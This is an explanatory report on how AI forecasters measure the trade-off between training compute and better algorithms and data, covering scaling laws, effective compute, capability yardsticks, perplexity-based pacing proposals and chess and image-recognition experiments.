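# Trading computation against better algorithms in AI: how the trade-off is measured and used in forecasting

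## What it means to trade computation against algorithms

An AI model's performance depends on how much computation its developer uses to train it and how well the training methods turn that computation into ability. Within limits, better methods can make up for less computation, and vice versa. Researchers who forecast AI progress try to measure how much computation a given improvement in methods can replace, because computation and methods improve at different speeds and for different reasons.

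OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, are an example. OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, attributes the gain to post-training, which follows pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly a hundred times more computation for pre-training than for post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason step by step then made post-training far more productive. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI suggests that with $2 million of post-training, $20 million of pre-training could now achieve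 what had taken $200 million. That would cut the total cost about ninefold, though the estimate rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

In this report, training compute means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in a model's final training run only. OpenAI probably used more computation in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because finding and testing new methods takes experiments. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company's spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

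Epoch AI also predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs once it had learned to apply the new methods at scale. Its later estimates support this prediction. In the Epoch AI data that Our World in Data (2026) presents, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the highest training compute of any model with an estimate, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, puts the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip at about 3 × 10^22 operations a year. At that rate, the training run would occupy about 31,000 chips continuously for a year.

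### Scaling laws and software progress

In this field, the most common way to judge whether two models perform equally well is to compare their pretraining loss. Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −ln p over text the model has not seen, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" and loss are the same number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats a good predictor as equivalent to a good compressor, and regards progress on this measure as the key to understanding advances in AI.

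Pretraining loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. If Epoch AI is right about where GPT-5's advantage came from, a comparison by pretraining loss would miss that advantage.

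A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as a model and its training data grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Training compute C is approximately 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more data. With the best choice, the formula reduces to

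L = E + k/C^γ

where k is a constant and γ = αβ/(α+β). If γ were 0.15, ten times the computation would remove about 29% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss would take about a hundred times the computation. Small differences in loss can therefore stand for large differences in computation.

Bengio and colleagues report that scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They stress that these laws are empirical, may break down beyond the range that developers have tried, and predict technical measures rather than usefulness. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it improved in line with scaling laws.

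Loss can also fall without extra computation when developers find better methods. Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Many writers call it "algorithmic progress", but Epoch AI called that name misleading in a 2026 newsletter post because much of the fall may come from better data. For the same reason, "algorithm quality" below includes data quality.

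Ho and colleagues put software progress into the scaling law by multiplying N and D. Suppose that a new method makes each parameter worth two old ones and each token of data worth three. The developer then gets the loss of a model with 2N parameters and 3D tokens, and since computation is proportional to the product of the two, the budget goes as far as one six times as large. Writing a for that multiplier gives

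L = E + k/(aC)^γ

Loss now depends on algorithm quality and training compute only through their product, a × C, so a record of falling loss cannot by itself separate them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses log-perplexity for OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Larger training runs, better methods or both could have caused the faster decline, and we would need to know each model's training compute to tell which.

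### The trade-off curve

The combinations of a and C that give the same performance form a trade-off curve. If performance depends only on a × C, then 10^24 operations with methods of quality 1 give the same result as 10^23 operations with methods of quality 10, or 10^22 with methods of quality 100.

On ordinary axes these points lie on a hyperbola. On logarithmic axes, with a on the horizontal axis and C on the vertical, they lie on a straight line of slope −1, because log a + log C is constant. A tenfold increase in a allows a tenfold reduction in C at the same performance. Each higher level of performance has its own parallel line, further up and to the right.

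Suppose a developer who has been training models with 10^24 operations at a = 1 discovers a method with a = 10. On the chart, the developer moves one step to the right, onto a higher line. It can stay there and use the same 10^24 operations to train a better model, or move straight down to the original line and train a model as good as the old one with 10^23 operations. Both describe the same improvement. The method reduces the computation needed to match the old model tenfold, whatever the slope of the scaling law, γ. The gain in performance from using the same computation depends on γ and may be small. The reducible loss falls by 29% if γ is 0.15, but by only 11% if γ is 0.05.

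Published charts more often show training compute on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. Epoch AI explains that better software shifts the whole curve on these charts to the left. The horizontal distance between the old and new curves shows how much less compute is needed for the same performance, and the vertical distance shows how much performance improves with the same compute.

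### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The horizontal distance has a name, the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out how to calculate it:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C by the old method.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same C and the new method.
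3. Estimate the training compute C′ that the old method would need to reach the new model's performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the old method would need five times the computation to match the new one's performance, the gain is 5. Both models must make the best use of their computation budgets, since otherwise the measured gain includes the benefit of correcting a badly planned training run.

Davidson and colleagues devised the compute-equivalent gain to compare techniques that researchers had tested on different benchmarks. They ran no experiments of their own and often could give only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters and additional training in using a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and, by their estimate, took 20 times as much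 computation to train, so the gain on those tests is above 20. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on examples of people following instructions, they put the gain above 3,900 at following instructions and found none on many other language benchmarks. A compute-equivalent gain is specific to one test and one older method, so using a single number for all of AI hides a good deal of variation.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated reference method:

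effective compute = a × C

A model trained with 10^25 operations, using methods ten times as efficient as those of 2020, has an effective compute of 10^26 operations relative to 2020. The figure would be different relative to another year's methods, so effective compute means little without a reference method.

The measure makes it easy to combine software with the price of hardware. In *GATE*, H is the number of operations a year that a dollar of hardware can perform, and S is the number of effective operations that each real operation is worth. A unit of effective compute then costs 1/(H × S) dollars, so doubling either H or S halves the price. The timing of the gains differs, because better software increases the effective compute of every chip a developer already owns, while better hardware helps only with new purchases.

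### How far one input can replace the other

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another while output stays fixed. Moving along a trade-off curve changes both the ratio of the two inputs and the rate of replacement, which is the amount of one input needed to replace a small unit of the other. The elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio that accompanies a 1% change in this rate. When it is near zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and wheels, and when it is very large, either input can be used in place of the other.

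The example in the table shows how much computation is needed to keep performance unchanged after algorithm quality falls. It uses the standard constant-elasticity formula, with both inputs weighted equally and starting at 1.

| Elasticity | Quality falls by a quarter | Quality halves | Quality falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |
| 1 | 1.33 times | 2 times | 10 times |
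| 2 | 1.29 times | 1.67 times | 2.84 times |

The rows differ greatly for large changes but only slightly for small ones, so data from a narrow range of models is not enough to determine which row applies. With an elasticity of 2, a developer could even make up for zero algorithm quality by using four times the computation.

The a × C form is the middle row. With an elasticity of one, enough of either input makes up for any shortfall in the other, as long as neither falls to zero. This is partly true by construction, because measuring algorithm quality as a compute-equivalent gain makes a × C correct at the scale of the measurement. The empirical claim is that the same value of a also holds for much smaller and much larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found important cases in which it does not, so they write the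 gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number.

In some cases, no exchange is possible. A model with a web browser can answer questions about events after its training data ended, and no amount of extra training on the old data would let a model without a browser do the same. The compute-equivalent gain on such questions is infinite, or more sensibly undefined. The a × C form is a reasonable approximation for pretraining loss over moderate distances, but it is much less reliable as support for the claim that today's methods could have produced a modern model on the computers of twenty years ago.

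### Why a forecast needs both growth rates

According to Our World in Data, the training compute of notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, doubling in a little under six months. Models count as notable for reasons such as setting a new state of the art or being widely used, so many were never the largest of their time. Bengio and colleagues put the growth at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. About half of the notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models, so the recent part of the trend is the least certain.

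The largest models are not always the best ones. Epoch AI observed in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times the training compute of GPT-4. Fivefold annual growth would have increased training compute more than fiftyfold over that period. A forecaster has to decide whether they are forecasting the largest training runs or the most capable models, and use the data for that group.

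Under the a × C form, growth in effective compute is the growth in training compute multiplied by the rate of software progress. Published estimates of software progress range from a little under threefold a year, by Ho and colleagues, to a best guess of about tenfold, by Epoch AI. Suppose some ability requires a thousand times today's effective compute. Growth in training compute alone, at 4.3-fold a year, would take 4.7 years to supply that. Adding software progress of threefold a year shortens the wait to 2.7 years, and tenfold shortens it to 1.8.

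Forecasts need the separate growth rates of computation and software as well as the combined rate. Effective compute grows about thirteenfold a year whether computation grows 4.3-fold and software threefold, or computation grows 1.3-fold and software tenfold. As long as both trends continue, the two cases give the same date for a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If training compute stops growing, that increase takes 6.3 years in the first case and three in the second. The split also matters for a developer whose budget is fixed at a hundredth of the leader's. It could match the leader's present model in about four years with threefold annual software progress, and in two with tenfold.

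## Choosing the performance level and counting the computation

Two published rates of software progress, one threefold a year and the other tenfold, can both be correct if their estimators held different things fixed. Anyone making an estimate has to decide which models count as equally good, and then which computation to count.

To choose the performance level, a researcher only needs a measure that shows when two models perform equally well. They can find that the training compute needed for 80% on some test has fallen tenfold without knowing whether the step from 80% to 85% is as large as the step from 60% to 65%. Whether those steps are equal matters when a forecaster compares the pace of progress in two periods or extends a trend to a level that no model has reached. The measure's durability always matters, because calculating a rate requires models from at least two dates whose scores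 can be told apart.

### Pretraining loss

Raschka (2026) stresses in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, not whether it succeeds at tasks. He adds that the loss still tracks perceived real-world performance remarkably well.

Loss has also stayed informative while many benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Its floor is the irreducible loss E, whose value is unknown, and this uncertainty affects any conversion from loss to computation. Suppose that loss falls from 0.90 to 0.88 and the scaling exponent γ is 0.15. If the floor is 0.80, a fifth of the reducible loss has gone, and the old methods would have needed about 4.4 times the computation to match it. If the floor is 0.50, only a twentieth has gone, and they would have needed about 1.4 times the computation. Researchers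 can estimate the floor from a set of training runs, but the estimate becomes less reliable as they extend it beyond those runs.

So equal percentage cuts in the reducible part of the loss correspond to equal multiples of computation, but equal absolute cuts in loss do not. Loss is even less closely tied to abilities. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some abilities appear only in models with a low enough loss, so extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot predict all of them.

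Comparing losses from different developers requires the same test text and a correction for the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose one model has a loss of 1.0 per token and averages four characters per token, while another has a loss of 1.1 and averages five. Per character, the losses are 0.25 and 0.22, so the second model predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token. Models from the same company can also use different tokenizers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's published losses may not correct for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

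### A single benchmark

A benchmark score is easier to interpret because it is the share of a set of tasks that a model gets right. But a benchmark quickly becomes less useful as models approach the maximum score. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, appeared in 2020, when the best language model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1, which was released in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

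Gains in a percentage score are hard to compare across its range, because scores bunch up near the bottom and the top. One common correction is to rescale the score so that guessing (25% on MMLU) counts as 0 and the practical ceiling as 1, and then take the log-odds of the rescaled score p, ln(p/(1−p)). The 11.5-percentage-point gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3 then becomes 1.15 units, and the 3.8-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 becomes 0.83. The later gain is a third as large as the earlier one in raw scores, but nearly three quarters as large after the correction. The correction depends on an assumption about how scores rise with ability.

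A single benchmark is useful for forecasting one skill, but it is a poor guide to general progress because developers can train models on similar questions. Doing so reduces the training compute needed to reach a given score, even if the model is no better at anything else.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human tests, and assumes that a model's share of correct answers on a benchmark is

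score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit below scores 27%, and a model two units above scores 88%. Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together from a large table of known scores. Not every model has to take every test, as the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, so old models and new ones can share a scale even if they have few benchmarks in common.

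The index can therefore remain useful after its current benchmarks become too easy, provided that people keep writing harder ones. Equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability only if the assumed curve is right and has the same basic shape for every benchmark. The zero point and the size of each unit are conventions, so a score of 150 does not mean that a model is 20% more capable than one that scores 125.

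Scores also depend on which benchmarks the index includes. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's own version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that the two versions differ because Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's at the high end.

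### The time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert would need for a task that the model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. One of METR's tasks, described in *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is to speed up a Python program by moving its work to a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

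A two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, but each doubling is not necessarily an equal gain in ability. Todd reports that many people expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because a model that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks may need little more to work for several months. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* objects that the longer tasks in METR's set also tend to need more specialist knowledge and harder problem-solving, so the measure mixes these demands with task length.

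Rapid progress also pushes time horizons beyond what existing tasks can measure. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes an update that puts the doubling time at about three and a half months for models from 2024 onwards. At that rate, a model line with a one-hour horizon would reach eight hours in under a year, and testers would need tasks that take people days or weeks, which are expensive to write and time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

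### How the yardstick changes the answer

Some of OpenAI's models rank differently depending on the measure used. The table's figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, which labels the capability scores as Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
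| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores are 22 points apart. Lorica gives the same two scores and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's base model (the model after pretraining), which could explain the similar losses. An estimate that holds loss fixed would show almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3. It would also rank GPT-4.5 above o3, even though GPT-4.5's capability score is 12 points lower.

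The choice of performance measure also affects whether and when progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, compared with a 40% acceleration in the time horizon in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. The timing fits the arrival of reasoning models, whose gains would mostly not show up in pretraining loss.

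Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), estimates how much progress happens at a constant loss. He collected 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters and release dates from January 2025 to July 2026. For each, he measured the base model's loss on text that postdates the training data, with a correction for the tokenizer. He then fitted a linear formula:

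ECI = constant + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c is the annual gain in ECI among models whose base models are equally good. It was estimated at 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast (35 to 75%).

The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on code, on web pages or on a miscellaneous mixture. This partly eases critics' concern that OpenAI's choice to publish losses on its own code could make recent models look better than they are, because developers now train them on more code. More drastic changes, such as using models from only one developer, moved the estimate further, but the error bars still included 52%.

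The interval is wide because there are only nineteen models and newer ones tend to have lower losses, which makes the effects of date and loss hard to separate. The 52% would fall to 42% if the 6.9 points were compared with the 16.6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the overall frontier. Some of the 6.9 points also came from more computation rather than better methods, so the figure is not a rate of software progress. Developers used more computation for post-training over these 18 months, and reasoning models use extra computation when they run.

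### The arguments over loss as a measure

Ivanov was responding to a policy proposal from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who argued in November 2026 that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki argued that perplexity reflects a broad range of capabilities and has remained informative for years.

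He also acknowledged its weaknesses, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Losses are hard to compare across companies, are poor indicators of particular dangers, and don't reflect advances made after pretraining. Their lowest possible value is also unknown. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the comparison problem fairly easily by building a shared test set.

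Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December that loss is an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit (quoted in full in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*). First, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability but barely changed loss. Second, a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the resulting model. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

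Larsen and colleagues illustrate the second drawback with a model that never produces the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. They expect an auditor to catch a trick this crude. But a new tokenizer or a different training objective could also change the loss, and in those cases it would be harder to tell whether the developer was cheating.

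Of these objections, the gains from reinforcement learning matter most for measuring past progress, because they restrict loss to questions about pretraining. Manipulation is a minor concern for existing records, since a developer has little reason to inflate its loss when no limit depends on it, but it would become a serious concern for records made under a limit. The effect on companies' incentives doesn't change the accuracy of past measurements. Despite these objections, Kaplan considers loss a far better measure of capability than total training compute, which doesn't reflect improvements in methods at all.

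### Operations, chip-hours or dollars

Once the performance level is fixed, the next step is to count the computation used to reach it. Operations are the best unit for measuring software progress because the count does not depend on which chips a developer owns. At the capacity *GATE* gives for an H100, the chip can perform about 3.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour, but the share of that capacity developers use varies. If engineers raise the share from 30% to 45%, a training run takes a third fewer chip-hours but the same number of operations.

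A rate of progress measured in dollars includes falling hardware prices as well as better algorithms. If better methods cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 3 in a year, and the price of each operation falls by a factor of 1.4, the total cost falls by a factor of 4.2. That figure is useful for a company's budget, but a forecaster who mistakes it for software progress and then adds a separate allowance for cheaper chips counts the fall in hardware prices twice.

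The choice of which training stages to count matters more than it used to. When post-training used about a hundredth as much computation as pretraining, leaving it out barely changed the total. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that by the time of Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, reinforcement learning used almost as much computation as pretraining. Suppose post-training grows from a hundredth of pretraining computation to an equal amount over two years. Counting only pretraining then understates growth in total computation by a factor of nearly two, or about 1.4 a year. If software progress appears to be fourfold a year based on that count, the correct rate is about 2.8-fold.

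An estimate that uses the ECI, a benchmark or the time horizon should count both pretraining and post-training compute, because post-training affects all of these scores. An estimate that uses pretraining loss should count only pretraining compute. Neither estimate should include research compute, because a developer who already knows the method can use it without repeating the experiments. An estimate of the compute used to find the method should include it.

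### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). The teacher's probabilities for each word carry more information than the text alone, so the student learns faster. DistilBERT, distilled from Google's language model BERT, is 40% smaller and, by its developers' measurements, keeps about 97% of BERT's performance.

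Suppose a student model performs almost as well as its teacher and uses 3% as much training compute. Counting only the student's training gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 33. But the student could not exist without the teacher, and including the teacher's training brings the total to 103%, which eliminates the saving. If developers train ten such students from one teacher and divide the teacher's compute equally among them, each student accounts for 13% (10% for its share of the teacher and 3% for its own training), and the gain is about 7.7.

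Whether to count the computation used to train the teacher depends on the question. A developer who can download the teacher for free needs to count only the 3%. Someone asking how little computation the field needs to reach the teacher's level for the first time should include all of the teacher's training. Leaving it out would credit better methods with an ability that came from a larger training run, and would suggest that progress could continue without such runs.

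Synthetic data, meaning training text generated by another model, raises the same problem and adds the computation used to generate the text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating a token takes about two operations per parameter of the generating model. If that model has ten times as many parameters as the student model trained on its text, and the student is trained on each token once, generating the text takes 20 operations for every six used to train the student. A published figure for the student's training compute would then leave out more than three quarters of the computation, even before counting the computation used to train the generating model.

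### A checklist for published rates

1. Find the yardstick and the level at which the estimate holds performance fixed. A rate at fixed pretraining loss does not cover gains from post-training.
2. Look at the scores of the oldest and newest models. If either is close to guessing or to the ceiling, the yardstick cannot measure the difference between them.
3. Check whether the conclusion needs equal steps. "The same score with a tenth of the computation" does not, but "progress has doubled in speed" does.
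4. For losses, check that the test text is the same and that the figures allow for different tokenizers. For the ECI, check whose version it is.
5. See whether the input is in operations, chip-hours or dollars, and do not add hardware gains to a rate that already contains them.
6. Check whether the count includes post-training, and whether its share grew during the period.
7. Ask whether any of the models learned from a larger one, and who paid for the larger one's training.

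## Measuring the trade-off by running old and new methods side by side

The most direct way to measure a compute-equivalent gain is to run the old and new methods under the same conditions. An experimenter who trains every model can use the same test, tokenizer and way of counting operations throughout, which removes most of the problems on the checklist above. These experiments are limited in scale, because few people can afford to train a series of large models just to compare methods.

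### Reading the distance between two curves

Suppose an experimenter trains models with an old and a new method at three compute budgets and gets these scores:

| Training compute | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 40% | 43% |
| 10^18 | 50% | 56% |
| 10^19 | 60% | 69% |

The old method's score rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. To match the new method's 56% at 10^18 operations, it would need about 4 × 10^18, so the gain there is 4. By the same calculation, the gain at 10^17 is 2. At 10^19 it would be about 8, but the old method never reached the new method's 69% in the experiment, so this figure depends on extending the old method's curve to 8 × 10^19 operations.

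The experimenter can avoid extrapolating by measuring how much compute the new method needs to match the old method's best score. The new method reaches that score, 60%, with about 2 × 10^18 operations, a fifth of what the old method used. The gain is therefore about a factor of 5 at the old method's score, compared with about 8 at the new method's score. The two figures would agree if the curves were parallel.

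Small errors in the scores matter a lot because one point on this test corresponds to about 26% more compute. Careful experimenters therefore repeat each run with different random starting values.

### Chess engines on old and new machines

Chess engines suit this method because anyone can run an old program on a new computer, or slow a new program to an old computer's speed. Here, computation means the run-time computation an engine uses to examine possible positions before each move. Elo ratings measure players' strength on a common scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the available points, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%.

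Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for an experiment comparing old and new chess engines at both old and modern hardware speeds. He wanted to separate better software from software that programmers had adapted to bigger computers. If a new engine can beat an old one on the old hardware with less computation, the software has improved even on the machines its predecessors were built for. If the old engine needs far more computation to match the new one at modern speeds, part of that larger gap may come from adaptation to bigger computers.

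In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke ran new software at old speeds by limiting the number of positions that Stockfish 8, one of the strongest classical engines, could examine. At the speed of a desktop chip from 1994, it played at about 2850 Elo, the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM had needed a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. A sequel, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), used measured engine speeds instead of general processor ratings and changed the desktop computer's date from 1994 to 1997. Desktop computers running the engines of their own time reached that level only in about 2006, so better software was equivalent to roughly ten years of hardware progress.

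In the sequel, hippke also measured how much each doubling of speed added to playing strength. Stockfish 8 played a copy of itself with half the thinking time, and hippke then kept halving the time, for twelve halvings in all. Each row of the table covers four halvings, which together cut the thinking time sixteenfold.

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3302 to 3205 | 97 |
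| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3205 to 2802 | 403 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2802 to 1903 | 899 |

A doubling of computation was worth between 14 and 335 points, depending on how much computation the engine was already using. Chess programmers often quote 70 points per doubling, which is about right only in the middle of the range of computation. The value of a doubling fell below 70 points at about 4 million positions per move for Houdini 3, compared with about 1 million for Stockfish 8.

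hippke (2021) ran the opposite experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, giving old engines more computation. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation (30 to 35) to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 with about 1/27 of the computation, though that test used only ten games. The two factors are similar, which suggests that adaptation to bigger computers explains little of the progress over those eight years. A good desktop processor became about eight times faster in the same period, so software contributed five doublings and hardware three.

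The split is less clear in Elo points. Eight times the computation raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on a rating list that covers many engines, but only 30% of the 631-point gap that Stockfish's developers found by playing versions against each other. Games between versions of the same engine tend to exaggerate differences in strength, and the ladder for Stockfish 8 probably does too.

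hippke also tested Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s. With equal computation on a modern processor, it drew 18 of 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 and lost the rest, which puts it 941 points behind. When hippke slowed Stockfish 13 down until the two were equal, Rebel was using about 800 times the computation.

Rebel's rating was only 274 points higher on modern hardware than on a 1994 Pentium, although hippke estimated that it had 200 times the computation. According to hippke, the gain was small because of diminishing returns, but the estimate of 200 may also be too high. It assumes that Rebel examined 90,000 positions per move on the Pentium. In hippke's other post, a slower Pentium running Stockfish examines 6,200 positions a second, so it would reach 90,000 in 15 seconds. If the rated games allowed three minutes a move, as was common in tournaments then, the increase in computation was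 closer to 16-fold, or four doublings worth nearly 70 points each, which is in line with the programmers' rule.

These factors exclude the computation developers used to build the engines. The omission matters more for recent versions, because Stockfish has used a small neural network to evaluate positions since version 12. Christiano asked entrants to exclude knowledge that came from large computers, or at least to measure its influence. A commenter on his post gave the example of KataGo, a Go program that plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while considering one line of play per move. Old Go programs could not reach that level even on large clusters, but KataGo's network took a great deal of computation to train.

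### Comparisons across fields and in image recognition

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was an early comparison of gains from algorithms and hardware across fields. She collected performance records for logic-problem solvers, chess and Go, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. In many of these areas, the gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from faster hardware. The records were noisy, and she mostly relied on other people's results instead of rerunning old programs, so her range is a rough guide to what is normal in computing.

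Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied the controlled method to neural networks in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They used AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to deep learning, as the baseline. Its top five guesses included the correct label for about 79% of images. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks from public code and counted the operations each needed to reach that accuracy. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. By their calculation, Moore's law would have reduced the cost 11-fold over the same seven years.

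Their experiment measures the computation needed to reach 2012 performance. It does not show how much computation AlexNet would need to match the best networks of 2019, if it could match them at all. Designers of later networks were aiming for much higher accuracy than 79%, so their designs did not necessarily reach the old target with the least computation possible.

### A grid of model recipes and data sets

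Hernandez and Brown kept the training images fixed, but language-model developers have changed their data as well as their models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, varied the two separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and covered the architecture, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) and settings such as the learning rate. They trained combinations, such as a 2019 recipe on 2025 data, using up to 10^19 operations.

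Patel and Han compared these models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Comparing their loss on one text would have been unfair, because each model was trained on a different kind of text. They repeated runs to reduce the noise. At 10^19 operations, the change in data from 2019 to 2025 was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, and the change in model recipes to multiplying it by 3.7.

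Patel and Han describe the efficiency gain from data as 3.24 times as large as the gain from model recipes, which is the ratio of the factors by which each improved efficiency. Measured in doublings of efficiency, data contributed 3.6 and model recipes 1.9, a ratio of nearly two to one.

They also tested whether better data helped new recipes more than old ones. A formula that adds a data effect to a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the two kinds of improvement seem mostly independent. If each doubling of compute raises scores by a constant amount, the equivalent compute gains from the two effects multiply, and the combined gain would be about 44-fold. The remaining 12% of the variation includes both noise and any real interaction, which could still matter for particular pairs of recipe and data.

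Data may not lead by as much in a large model, for two reasons. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit more from careful selection because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. A large model may do better with a bigger, less selective collection than with many passes over a small one. The choice of measure may also favour data. Some curators train a classifier to find text that improves model performance, and text chosen this way may help more with benchmark questions, which it resembles, than with prediction in general.

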